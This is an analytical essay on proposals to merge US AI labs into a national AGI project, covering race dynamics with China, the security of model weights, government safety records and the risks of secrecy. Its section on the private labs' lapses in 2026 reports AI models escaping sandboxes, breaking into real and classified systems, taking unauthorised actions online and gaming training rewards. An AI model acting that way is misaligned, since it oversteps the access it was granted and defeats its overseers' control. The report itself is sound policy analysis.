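Forethought points out that using the lead to slow down for safety might become politically harder after a merger, even if the lead had grown. Officials who had asked Congress for $244 billion a year to beat China would have to explain why they had stopped development while China was still catching up. The Manhattan Project carried on after Germany's bomb programme had failed.

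Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a similar point about Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to build a lead that it could "cash in" for safety work. They object that he assumed Washington would want to use it that way. They write that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of global AI dominance but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be under control. This criticism is a little harsh, since the administration had just signed a safety accord with the labs, but the accord sets no limit on the speed of development.

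Forethought's best guess is that a merger would probably intensify the race with China. It says the main way this could be wrong is that China might not have enough compute to speed up as much as the United States. The figures on chips give some support to this possibility, since China can pool the chips it has but cannot quickly make a hundred times more.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, go further and argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. They start from two assumptions that supporters of racing need. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and care about their own survival above all. They do not defend either assumption, but ask what would happen if both were true.

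China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence, because the finished system could disable China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. They could start with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres, and might prefer the risk of a wider war to certain defeat.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might avoid this danger:

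- **China might not understand what superintelligence could do.** But then China would not be racing to build it, and the United States would have no race to win.
- **The United States might keep the project secret.** This would be very difficult, since other countries could notice the construction, the power use and the movements of leading researchers.
- **China might hold back because it expected to win.** But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

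Good security doesn't solve the problem either, because if China can't keep up by stealing the project's work, it has more reason to attack. A highly centralised project might also be easier to destroy in a single strike.

Even if the project survives all this, its AI would have to improve very suddenly to give a decisive advantage, since rivals could copy or interrupt gradual progress. But sudden progress leaves the least time to work out how to control each new system. Losing control of an AI powerful enough to defeat China's armed forces would be terrible. If people did control it, the few in charge could use it against their own country's institutions.

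This argument is strong against anyone who accepts both assumptions and wants to race, but weaker against the merger itself. Private companies racing to build the same system would also threaten China, while a merged project that moved slowly and let foreigners inspect it might not. However, the Commission wanted a race, and Aschenbrenner wanted the project to build AGI fast.

### When would both countries hold back?

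Even if a race is dangerous, staying out of it may be more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival will choose the 10 percent risk. It would hold back if inspections or a treaty could bring the risk from China below 10 percent.

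They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table appears to swap the other two payoffs by mistake. For the game to work as they describe, a country that races alone should get 2 and a country that holds back alone should get 0.

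With those payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 11 percent likely to do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that even imperfect inspection could be enough. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoff for holding back alone. If that payoff were -20 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to 72 percent. Under their own assumption about military power, holding back alone could mean total defeat, so the higher threshold may be closer to the truth.

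The argument that inspection is possible is more convincing. Countries often reject arms control because inspectors would learn too many military secrets, but a giant training site is easier to tell apart from ordinary business and can be kept separate from military computers. Epoch AI tracks Chinese data centres from satellite images, partly by checking whether the cooling fans are turning. Such monitoring would stop working if better algorithms let a country train superintelligence with far fewer chips, or spread the training over many small sites.

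### Sabotage between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes another way countries might restrain each other, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that might gain a decisive advantage, and progress stays slow because nobody wants to provoke an attack.

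Barnett and Scher explain that mutual sabotage would be a delicate arrangement because each country must be able to see the other's progress and damage its project if necessary. Security therefore has to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in a rival state. Excellent security is one of the main attractions of a merger, but a national project that had it would undermine the arrangement. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as lower under mutual sabotage than in a national project, but the risk of war as high in both.

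Rendall and colleagues doubt that a preventive war is likely in the near future. Superintelligence still sounds like science fiction to many politicians, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over a data centre that seems harmless. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. But they think leaders could change their minds if a rival's AI were clearly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and it already has a dispute with China over Taiwan that they could fight about.

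A merger might make sabotage more tempting by giving China one obvious target and a clear sign of American intentions. It would also give Beijing a single organisation to negotiate with and inspect, if Washington allowed that.

### Does the fear of catastrophe slow anyone down?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows that once a race has started, a bigger possible disaster need not make countries more careful, because a catastrophe would hurt a country whether or not it had gone first. Firms keep racing for the same reason in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model.

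Suppose China is about to deploy a superintelligence, and the United States could deploy its own first. Whichever country deploys first has a 90 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each country loses 1,000. The United States should expect to lose 10 by going first and 100 by waiting. If each country would lose 10,000 in the catastrophe, the expected losses are 910 and 1,000. Going first is better by 90 in both cases, because the expected loss from catastrophe is the same whichever country goes first.

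This works only if China will deploy no matter what the United States does. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, who consider countries that have not yet begun to race. In their model, both countries can settle on developing AI safely if the harm from losing control is greater than the benefit of being first. The two results suggest that a deal would be much easier to reach before either country starts a crash programme. A merger that the government presented as part of a race might therefore make a later deal harder.

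Tan finds that sharing the prize also helps, since a country has less reason to rush if it will benefit from a rival's success. Aschenbrenner's offer to share the gains with countries that give up their own projects would be one way to share it, if China believed the offer.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models how the size of the lead affects whether two countries pause or race, when racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the two are almost level and neither fears catastrophe enough, both race. If both fear it greatly, both pause, and in between they may pause together if they trust each other. In another case, the leading country pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the other races in the hope of overtaking it.

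This gives the lead argument some support. A merger that put the United States far enough ahead could make it rational for Washington to pause alone. But China might keep racing, and the less careful country could then win. Roussel and colleagues also find that countries are more willing to pause if the winner's advantage is small or if they are unsure that superintelligence is possible. A huge American project could suggest to Beijing that Washington was sure superintelligence was possible and would give the winner a large advantage.

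### Is China racing anyway?

Supporters of a national project can reply that China may race whatever the United States does. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese Communist Party to launch "a formidable AGI effort" of its own. If he is right, an American project would provoke little that China would not do anyway.

Some evidence supports his view. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. China's data centres are also growing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia whose computing power rose from the equivalent of 19,000 H100 chips in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026.

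But Alibaba is a company, and its plan shows no more about a national project than OpenAI's plans do in the United States. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site to reach only 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. Berg and Ho's American project would have almost 200 times as many. The site has cost about $6.4 billion so far, a small fraction of what the American project would spend in a year. The slow growth could reflect China's shortage of chips as much as its intentions, so it doesn't prove that Beijing doesn't want to race.

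Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, at least in public. They see less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying, they note, comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat. They also think American policy is inconsistent, since a government determined to win such a race would be unlikely to sell its rival H200 chips.

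China could still have a secret programme, or start one later. But if a programme on the scale of Berg and Ho's is as hard to hide as Katzke and Futerman believe, other countries would probably see signs of it. The US government could prepare for a merger and wait for those signs before going ahead. Waiting would use up some of the time Aschenbrenner wanted for building a competent project, but acting on a mistaken belief about China could create the race he feared.

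### An international project instead

Barnett and Scher think a national project is unlikely to achieve its goals. It would have to do seven things: stay ahead of China, keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists, avoid a war, find enough compute and good enough methods, keep control of its AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and avoid a seizure of power at home. If it had an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 21 percent chance of succeeding at all seven. The real chances are unknown and surely connected, but the example shows why succeeding at most of the seven would not be enough.

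They do admit that a national project could help achieve the worldwide halt they prefer, because the government would have fewer American developers to stop. The project could also switch to developing ways to check that other countries had stopped.

Another proposal is to build advanced AI in one international project, perhaps with every other country agreeing not to compete with it. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. If China took part, it would have less reason to race or attack. But the members would have to agree on who ran the project and who could use its results, and check that nobody had a secret project at home. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan over similar problems.

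Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if these larger plans fail, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American labs could likewise share safety methods with Chinese labs without merging first, and sharing might be harder for a secret national project.

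## Would one project be better protected and more careful?

The US government could probably guard one project better than AI companies guard their models today, but it could give several companies most of the same protection. The evidence that a single project would also be more careful is weaker. Governments have caused some serious disasters with dangerous technology, including at the plants that made plutonium for American atomic bombs.

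### How well do the labs guard their weights?

RAND calls a model's weights the crown jewels of an AI developer's work. In a 2024 report, its researchers and outside co-authors identified 38 ways to attack them, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They also defined five levels of security, based on the strongest attacker a lab could probably keep out:

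| Level | Strongest attacker the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a disloyal employee |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading state's spies |
| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states |

The top security level is very demanding. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out its requirements, assumes attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known.

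The Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported on December 4, 2026, that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said publicly that neither was fully at level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic had admitted in August that it could not keep out state hackers using advanced methods. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, also placed most frontier labs between levels 2 and 3.

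Even a small company can get past a frontier lab's security. In July the startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employees' accounts, according to *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026). Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude and was taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). A foreign spy could have used the same weakness without reporting it. Harjas argues that the labs should stop building more advanced AI until they can keep out state hackers.

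The labs have started to act a little more like intelligence agencies. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and tents. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services to watch its staff, and says people regularly apply for its jobs under false identities. Meta keeps its superintelligence lab in a building other employees cannot enter.

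Physical security doesn't prevent distillation, since a distiller only has to question a model, as any customer can. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that three US security agencies said in September that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models. A national project could prevent this by selling nothing to the public, but if it sold access to its best models, it would have the same problem as the American companies.

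### Which weaknesses would a merger remove?

If four labs merged, attackers would have one login system to break into instead of four, and defenders would have one set of software to check. Forethought accepts this, but points out that other weaknesses grow with the total number of people and buildings. A project much bigger than the labs it replaced could therefore be easier to steal from.

When Forethought published its note, a reader objected that, for the same total resources, a merger would leave attackers fewer ways in. One author replied that the resources might not stay the same, since the government could, for example, merge three labs of 100 people each and then expand the project to 1,000 people to beat China.

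Suppose each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of passing the weights to a foreign state. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 26 percent with 300 employees and 63 percent with 1,000. If government vetting cut each person's chance to 1 in 5,000, the chance with 1,000 employees would fall to 18 percent. So a big project could be safer than the three labs, but only if better vetting made up for the extra staff.

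Labs can also get much of this benefit by giving fewer people access to the weights. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it has cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data.

Another reader argued that several labs are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief can choose which one to rob. How much this matters depends on how far the labs are behind one another. In the earlier example, lab B is three months behind lab A, and the best Chinese lab is seven months behind A. If China steals B's weights, the American lead falls from seven months to three. If A and B have merged, there is no weaker lab to rob, but a successful theft eliminates the whole lead.

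The author replied that several labs do not have to be as secure as a single project, as long as each is secure enough. The author expected that the government could provide level 4 security, and maybe level 5, to between two and five projects. This is only a guess, and the two sides would need to find out how many labs the government has enough skilled people to protect. The risk of theft is a strong reason to merge the labs if it can protect only one, but a weak reason if it can protect four.

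### What only a state can provide

Companies can interview applicants and check their references. Governments can also search intelligence files and investigate their finances and foreign contacts. They can put armed guards around a data centre and prosecute employees who reveal classified information. Their spies may learn that a foreign agency is planning an attack.

None of this requires the government to own the lab. Thousands of private American companies already hold classified material under government security rules, with vetted staff and approved buildings. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should take responsibility for the labs' security rather than leave it to their commercial judgement. Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the labs. Anne Neuberger, a former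 deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

Some security requirement is probably necessary, because a lab that adopted strong security alone might fall behind. According to Mehta, Rosen says the labs would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what staff can see, and all of this could delay their research. A merger would remove the worry about falling behind American rivals, and so would a rule that applied to every lab.

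Full American security clearances also go only to citizens. A merged project that required them for everyone would lose many foreign researchers, some of whom might then work for a rival country.

State protection has also failed. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, an isolated site under military guard, and gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of it. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen records on 21.5 million people from the background checks it uses to decide whom to trust with secrets.

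AI may also have made classified networks less safe. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the National Security Agency, Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explains that the remark spread online without its context. The break-in was part of a controlled exercise, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, and no government agency had publicly confirmed Warner's account when IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* appeared. If he was even roughly right, moving the weights to a classified network would not be enough to stop an enemy with a similar model from stealing them, or to stop a model inside the project from escaping.

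### Would one project attract more attacks?

Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. China might also attack it sooner, before its defences were ready. A reader doubted that early attacks would matter much, since the stolen models would still be fairly weak. The author agreed that early attacks might not matter much, but was not confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous.

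Another reader wanted to compare a merged project with separate labs once their models were equally capable. A merged project might reach that level sooner, but the weights would be just as valuable to a thief in both cases. The author replied that China would still try harder to steal from the merged project, because a national effort would show that the US government thought AGI was decisive.

Forethought concludes that a merger would be more useful against terrorists and weaker states than against China. Making theft ten times harder might stop a criminal group, but a great power could spend ten times as much on it. That seems right, and it means a merger would offer the least protection against China, which Aschenbrenner considered the main threat of theft.

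### Fewer projects, fewer chances of a disaster?

Another argument for a merger is that fewer projects would mean fewer chances of an accident. One reader of Forethought's note compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Some balls are aligned systems, which do what their developers intend, and others are misaligned. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the world should draw as few balls as possible, and four projects will draw more balls than one project will.

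Forethought's author had two replies. More projects also mean more attempts to build an aligned system, and a misaligned AI would be more dangerous if it had no powerful aligned systems to oppose it. The dispute depends on whether good systems could stop a bad one, and on whether the labs would make the same mistakes. Suppose each project builds one system, with a 10 percent chance that it is misaligned:

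| Assumption | Risk with one project | Risk with four projects |
|---|---|---|
| One bad system is enough, and the labs' mistakes are unrelated | 10% | 34% |
| All labs make the same mistake | 10% | 10% |
| Good systems can stop bad ones, and the labs' mistakes are unrelated | 10% | 0.01% |

The last row is surely too optimistic. Labs hire each other's staff, read the same research and train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one lab's methods would often appear in the others'. Aligned AIs might also be unable to stop a misaligned one in time. If a misaligned AI released an engineered virus, for example, an aligned AI would have to design, make and distribute a vaccine while people were dying.

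But the first row exaggerates the benefit of a merger. The number of draws depends on how many systems people build, and a merged project that trained four models would draw four times. Its director could decide to train fewer, which is the real advantage of having one person in charge. The 10 percent would also rise if the labs rushed, and fall if a project used its lead to test more. So even someone who accepts the urn argument needs a reason to expect the project to be careful.

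### Seven features of a careful project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but warns that a careless project could do more damage to national security than leaving the work with companies. The report proposes seven safety features for such a project:

| Feature | How it would work | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting** | Staff report to leaders at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and when a model gains a listed ability | Leaders hear of a danger too late, or staff stay silent for fear of retaliation |
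| **Pauses** | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer halts need senior approval | A dangerous run continues while staff look for someone with authority |
| **A board** | Civilian experts, with powers from Congress, approve each major step | Leaders accept a risk of catastrophe because they fear being overtaken |
| **Audit and risk monitoring** | One team looks for faults in the safety methods, and another estimates the risk | Fixes that seem to work hide deeper faults, and the people who want to continue judge the danger |
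| **A geopolitics division** | A separate office tracks foreign progress and plans for crises | The project rushes because it overestimates its rivals |
| **Verification research** | A national laboratory develops ways to check that other countries obey a treaty | Countries want to stop but cannot trust each other to do so |
| **A plan for automated research** | The board limits what AI researchers may do and how much they may speed up the work | People can no longer check what the AI is doing |

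The ideas came partly from semi-structured interviews with people Hastings-Woodhouse describes only as experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't say how many there were, what they were asked or how far they agreed, so the interviews add little evidence that the features would work. The precedents provide better support, though they vary in quality.

Some precedents are encouraging. The proposed emergency channel copies a system that American agencies use to alert the President to urgent threats, which cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. The power to pause resembles that of workers on a Toyota production line, who can pull a cord to stop the line if they suspect a fault.

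The precedents for a powerful board are weaker. In 1945 the scientists who advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee were not full members, and the committee itself could only advise. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants, can make recommendations that the Energy Department may reject. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board to have binding authority, more like that of the commission that regulates civilian nuclear power.

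Before each important step, such as starting a training run or letting a new model do research inside the project, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. For nuclear reactors, for example, the regulator's goal is fewer than one large-scale core meltdown in 10,000 years. Nobody can yet make a full safety case for a model much more capable than today's, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that the project would have to pause, and accepts that the project's features would delay AGI.

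A project created to win a race would have strong reasons to weaken its safeguards. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that false beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious, and the project accepted a small risk that its first test would ignite the atmosphere. The geopolitics division would be separate from the developers so that the developers could not exaggerate a foreign threat to justify going faster, but the President and Congress still could.

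As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, a single project would have one real advantage over competing companies, because it could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without losing to a careless American rival. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it.

### How careful have governments been?

In 1954 Congress gave the US Atomic Energy Commission the job of both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. The Commission also made and tested nuclear weapons. It exploded about a hundred of them above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962, while assuring people downwind that they were safe. In 1997 researchers at the National Cancer Institute estimated that radioactive iodine from the tests would cause about 49,000 cases of thyroid cancer, with a plausible range of 11,000 to 212,000.

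In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave civilian nuclear safety to a new regulator, largely because critics thought no agency could both promote an industry and regulate it properly. An AGI project that judged the safety of its own models would have the same conflict. The proposed board is meant to prevent this, but its members would need to be willing to oppose the President who appointed them.

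The Hanford site in Washington State made plutonium for the government from 1944 to the late 1980s. Private contractors ran it, as they might run a national AGI project. In December 1949 its staff deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air in a military experiment on detecting Soviet plutonium plants. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a privately owned power station, released roughly 15 curies. Hanford also left 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks, and about a million gallons are thought to have leaked.

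The Soviet Union had no commercial race, but its biological weapons programme still had a deadly accident. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later identified 77 patients, of whom at least 66 died. Most of the patients had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind. The researchers estimated that the escaped spores might have weighed less than a gram. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

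These cases show that governments can be reckless without commercial competition, though each government was competing with a foreign enemy, as an American AGI project would be. They do not show that companies would have done better. A leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. State projects can also be very safe. The US Navy, by its own count, has run reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, although the same office designs and regulates them.

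### The private labs' lapses in 2026

The private labs' recent record is also poor. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw before the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack first, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*).

Anthropic then checked its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered real computer systems. An outside company had left its test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic admits that it had relied mostly on that one layer of defence, with no monitor to stop a model in real time. In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

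Anthropic also had more ordinary failures. It ran 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). A few contractors also got hold of a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off their access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The security blog ai.rud.is (2026) pointed out that the company's monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

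In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing the recent incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Most of the detail about these lapses comes from Anthropic, but that may be only because it publishes more than its rivals.

Some of the lapses seem to have been caused by haste. By the spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. When it froze changes to them for about a month, it found faults in more than a tenth of those in use, including some that rewarded a model for cheating. A project under less pressure might have checked them first. But people on any project could connect a test wrongly or protect a key badly, and a merger would do little to prevent that.

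The company did sometimes slow down despite competition. Besides the month-long freeze, it discarded three days of training in February after a model began to game its rewards, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These pauses lasted days or weeks, while supporters of a merger want months of testing.

Having a rival also helped expose the problem. Anthropic began looking for break-ins by its own models because OpenAI had disclosed one. A single project would have had no American competitor to warn it.

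## Would a national project militarise AI and hide it from scrutiny?

Outsiders could study the AI break-ins of summer 2026 because the organisations involved published what they knew. Rendall and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI, the independent evaluator METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. If a government project had run the same tests, officials could have classified all the findings. Critics expect this secrecy from any project that treats AGI as a weapon, and they think that calling AGI a weapon makes an arms race more likely.

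### How something becomes a matter of security

Suppose smoke from a power station drifts over a border and kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. The neighbour will probably complain and negotiate. If a missile from the same place killed only five people, the neighbour might bomb the launch site, because its people would see the missile as an attack on their country and accept a much more extreme response.

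In what political scientists call securitisation, someone with authority, such as a president, declares that something threatens a group's survival. If the audience agrees, it will tolerate measures it would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency spending or war. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in a 1998 book.

The speaker also chooses whose survival to describe as at stake. A president could say that superintelligence threatens the United States because China might build it first, which is a reason to hurry and keep secrets. Or the president could call it a threat to everybody because nobody may be able to control it, which is a reason for shared limits and inspections.

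Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, studied why governments so rarely treat a danger in the second way. In his dissertation, summarised on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he examined atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and AI since 2014. He concluded that the great powers have to agree before anyone can protect humanity as a whole, and that they fail to agree when they fear each other more than the common threat.

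In July 2024 a critic used Sears's theory to argue that Aschenbrenner is helping to cause the race with China that he predicts. On this view, if American officials believe their country must win, they will start a project that alarms China, and China's reaction will seem to prove them right. A pause or a joint project will then look like surrender.

In the late 1950s, a false belief about a rival helped justify a large American military build-up. Politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four when the United States had dozens.

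The critic's evidence about Aschenbrenner himself is weaker. Aschenbrenner used the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times, which shows what he emphasised but not how much influence he had. The critic also argued that AGI might be too expensive to build soon unless governments paid for it as a matter of survival. That looks less likely now, because Berg and Ho found that American companies were already on course to spend as much as a national project would.

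Aschenbrenner answers the main charge, that a national project would militarise AI, in Situational Awareness. He thinks superintelligence will be a military matter "whether we like it or not", because of what it can do. He expects governments to act once enough scientists are convinced, as they did with the atomic bomb. Generals will want a model that can break into any military network, whatever it is called. The American export controls of June 2026 fit this account, since they were reportedly a response to the models' skill at hacking.

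He is probably right that governments will notice such abilities on their own. But China and the United States could respond either by racing or by agreeing on limits, because a model that can break into every network threatens them both. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, adds that the two kinds of security overlap, because a state that ignores threats to civilisation endangers its own survival.

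### The attempt to control the atom

Governments faced this choice over nuclear technology after the Second World War. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, proposed that a United Nations agency own the world's uranium mines and every dangerous nuclear plant. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote much of the plan, published as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. It would have left countries and companies as free as possible to do safer research.

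Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He wanted swift punishment for countries that cheated, with no Soviet veto, and a survey of Soviet uranium before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet Union instead proposed destroying all atomic bombs within three months and keeping the veto. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively killed it. The number of nuclear weapons then rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

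This fits Sears's theory. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how support among politicians and the public for international control in general had already dropped in February 1946, after news broke of Soviet atomic spies. Even scientists supported it less once they heard rumours that Congress would investigate their colleagues.

But Zaidi and Dafoe also think the negotiations would have failed anyway. Stalin was committed to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed military secrets that Moscow thought it needed to survive. Better arguments in the United States could not have changed that. The case therefore shows that fear of a rival can weaken support for international control, but it is poor evidence that international control would have worked without that fear.

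The prospects for AI are better in that neither country has superintelligence yet, so neither would have to give it up. But verification would be harder, because inspectors can find a uranium plant more easily than they can tell a dangerous AI program from a harmless one.

Waiting could also make agreement harder. Matthew Rendall argues in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that when nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about how dangerous they were, and by the time most people recognised the danger, governments had come to depend on the weapons. An AGI project could become just as hard to close once it had secure sites, a large budget and a place in the country's war plans.

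### Secrecy inside the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves divided the Manhattan Project's work into compartments, so that people knew only what they needed for their own jobs. Scientists had first tried to censor themselves, but the army's formal rules soon replaced their efforts, according to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, Physics Today's review of Alex Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data*. Many of the physicists thought these rules went against the ideals of science, as Harris (2021) notes in *How nuclear information has been hidden*.

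Compartmentalising information could also be dangerous. Most workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what it was for. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that a visiting colleague saw them storing it in a way that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. The officers there knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and thought they had too little to worry about, because nobody had told them that a much smaller amount could be dangerous in water. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, and the army let him tell the staff what they needed to know.

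The same thing could happen in an AGI project if one team knew that a model sometimes deceived its testers and another team, unaware of this, used the model to write security software. A director could fix the problem by relaxing the rules, as the army did, but someone with access to both teams would have to notice it first.

Secrecy also misled war planners and the president about the size of the US nuclear arsenal. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, a January 1946 plan for war against the Soviet Union was based on having 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

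Groves believed the American nuclear monopoly would last for many years because the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The secrecy rules made it hard for them to challenge Groves, who could always reply that he knew things they did not. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

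The director of an AGI project could win arguments about China's progress or a model's faults in the same way. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a separate office to track foreign projects would help with the arguments about China, as long as its staff could see the evidence and take their disagreements to the President.

### What Congress and the Vice President knew

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and most of the members of Congress who approved the money did not know what it was for. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating waste in military spending, began asking about the plutonium plant at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked him to stop, and he agreed. Stimson briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944. Truman became vice president in January 1945, but learned almost nothing more until President Roosevelt died in April. He then had less than four months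 to understand the bomb before the United States used it.

No government could completely hide an AGI project today, because the project would need too much money and electricity. But members of Congress who knew the project existed might still not know what its models could do or how often they misbehaved.

### Petition and protest

Leo Szilard, the physicist who drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt, tried to influence how the government used the bomb. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned Truman not to use it against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, and Groves held on to it until August. Truman apparently did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima. After the war, army officers stopped Szilard from publishing it.

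The petition might not have changed Truman's mind, since Oppenheimer and three other senior scientists had already advised the government that they saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb. But Truman should have been able to read both opinions. AI researchers who objected to a dangerous training run would need a way to reach the President or Congress that the project's director could not block.

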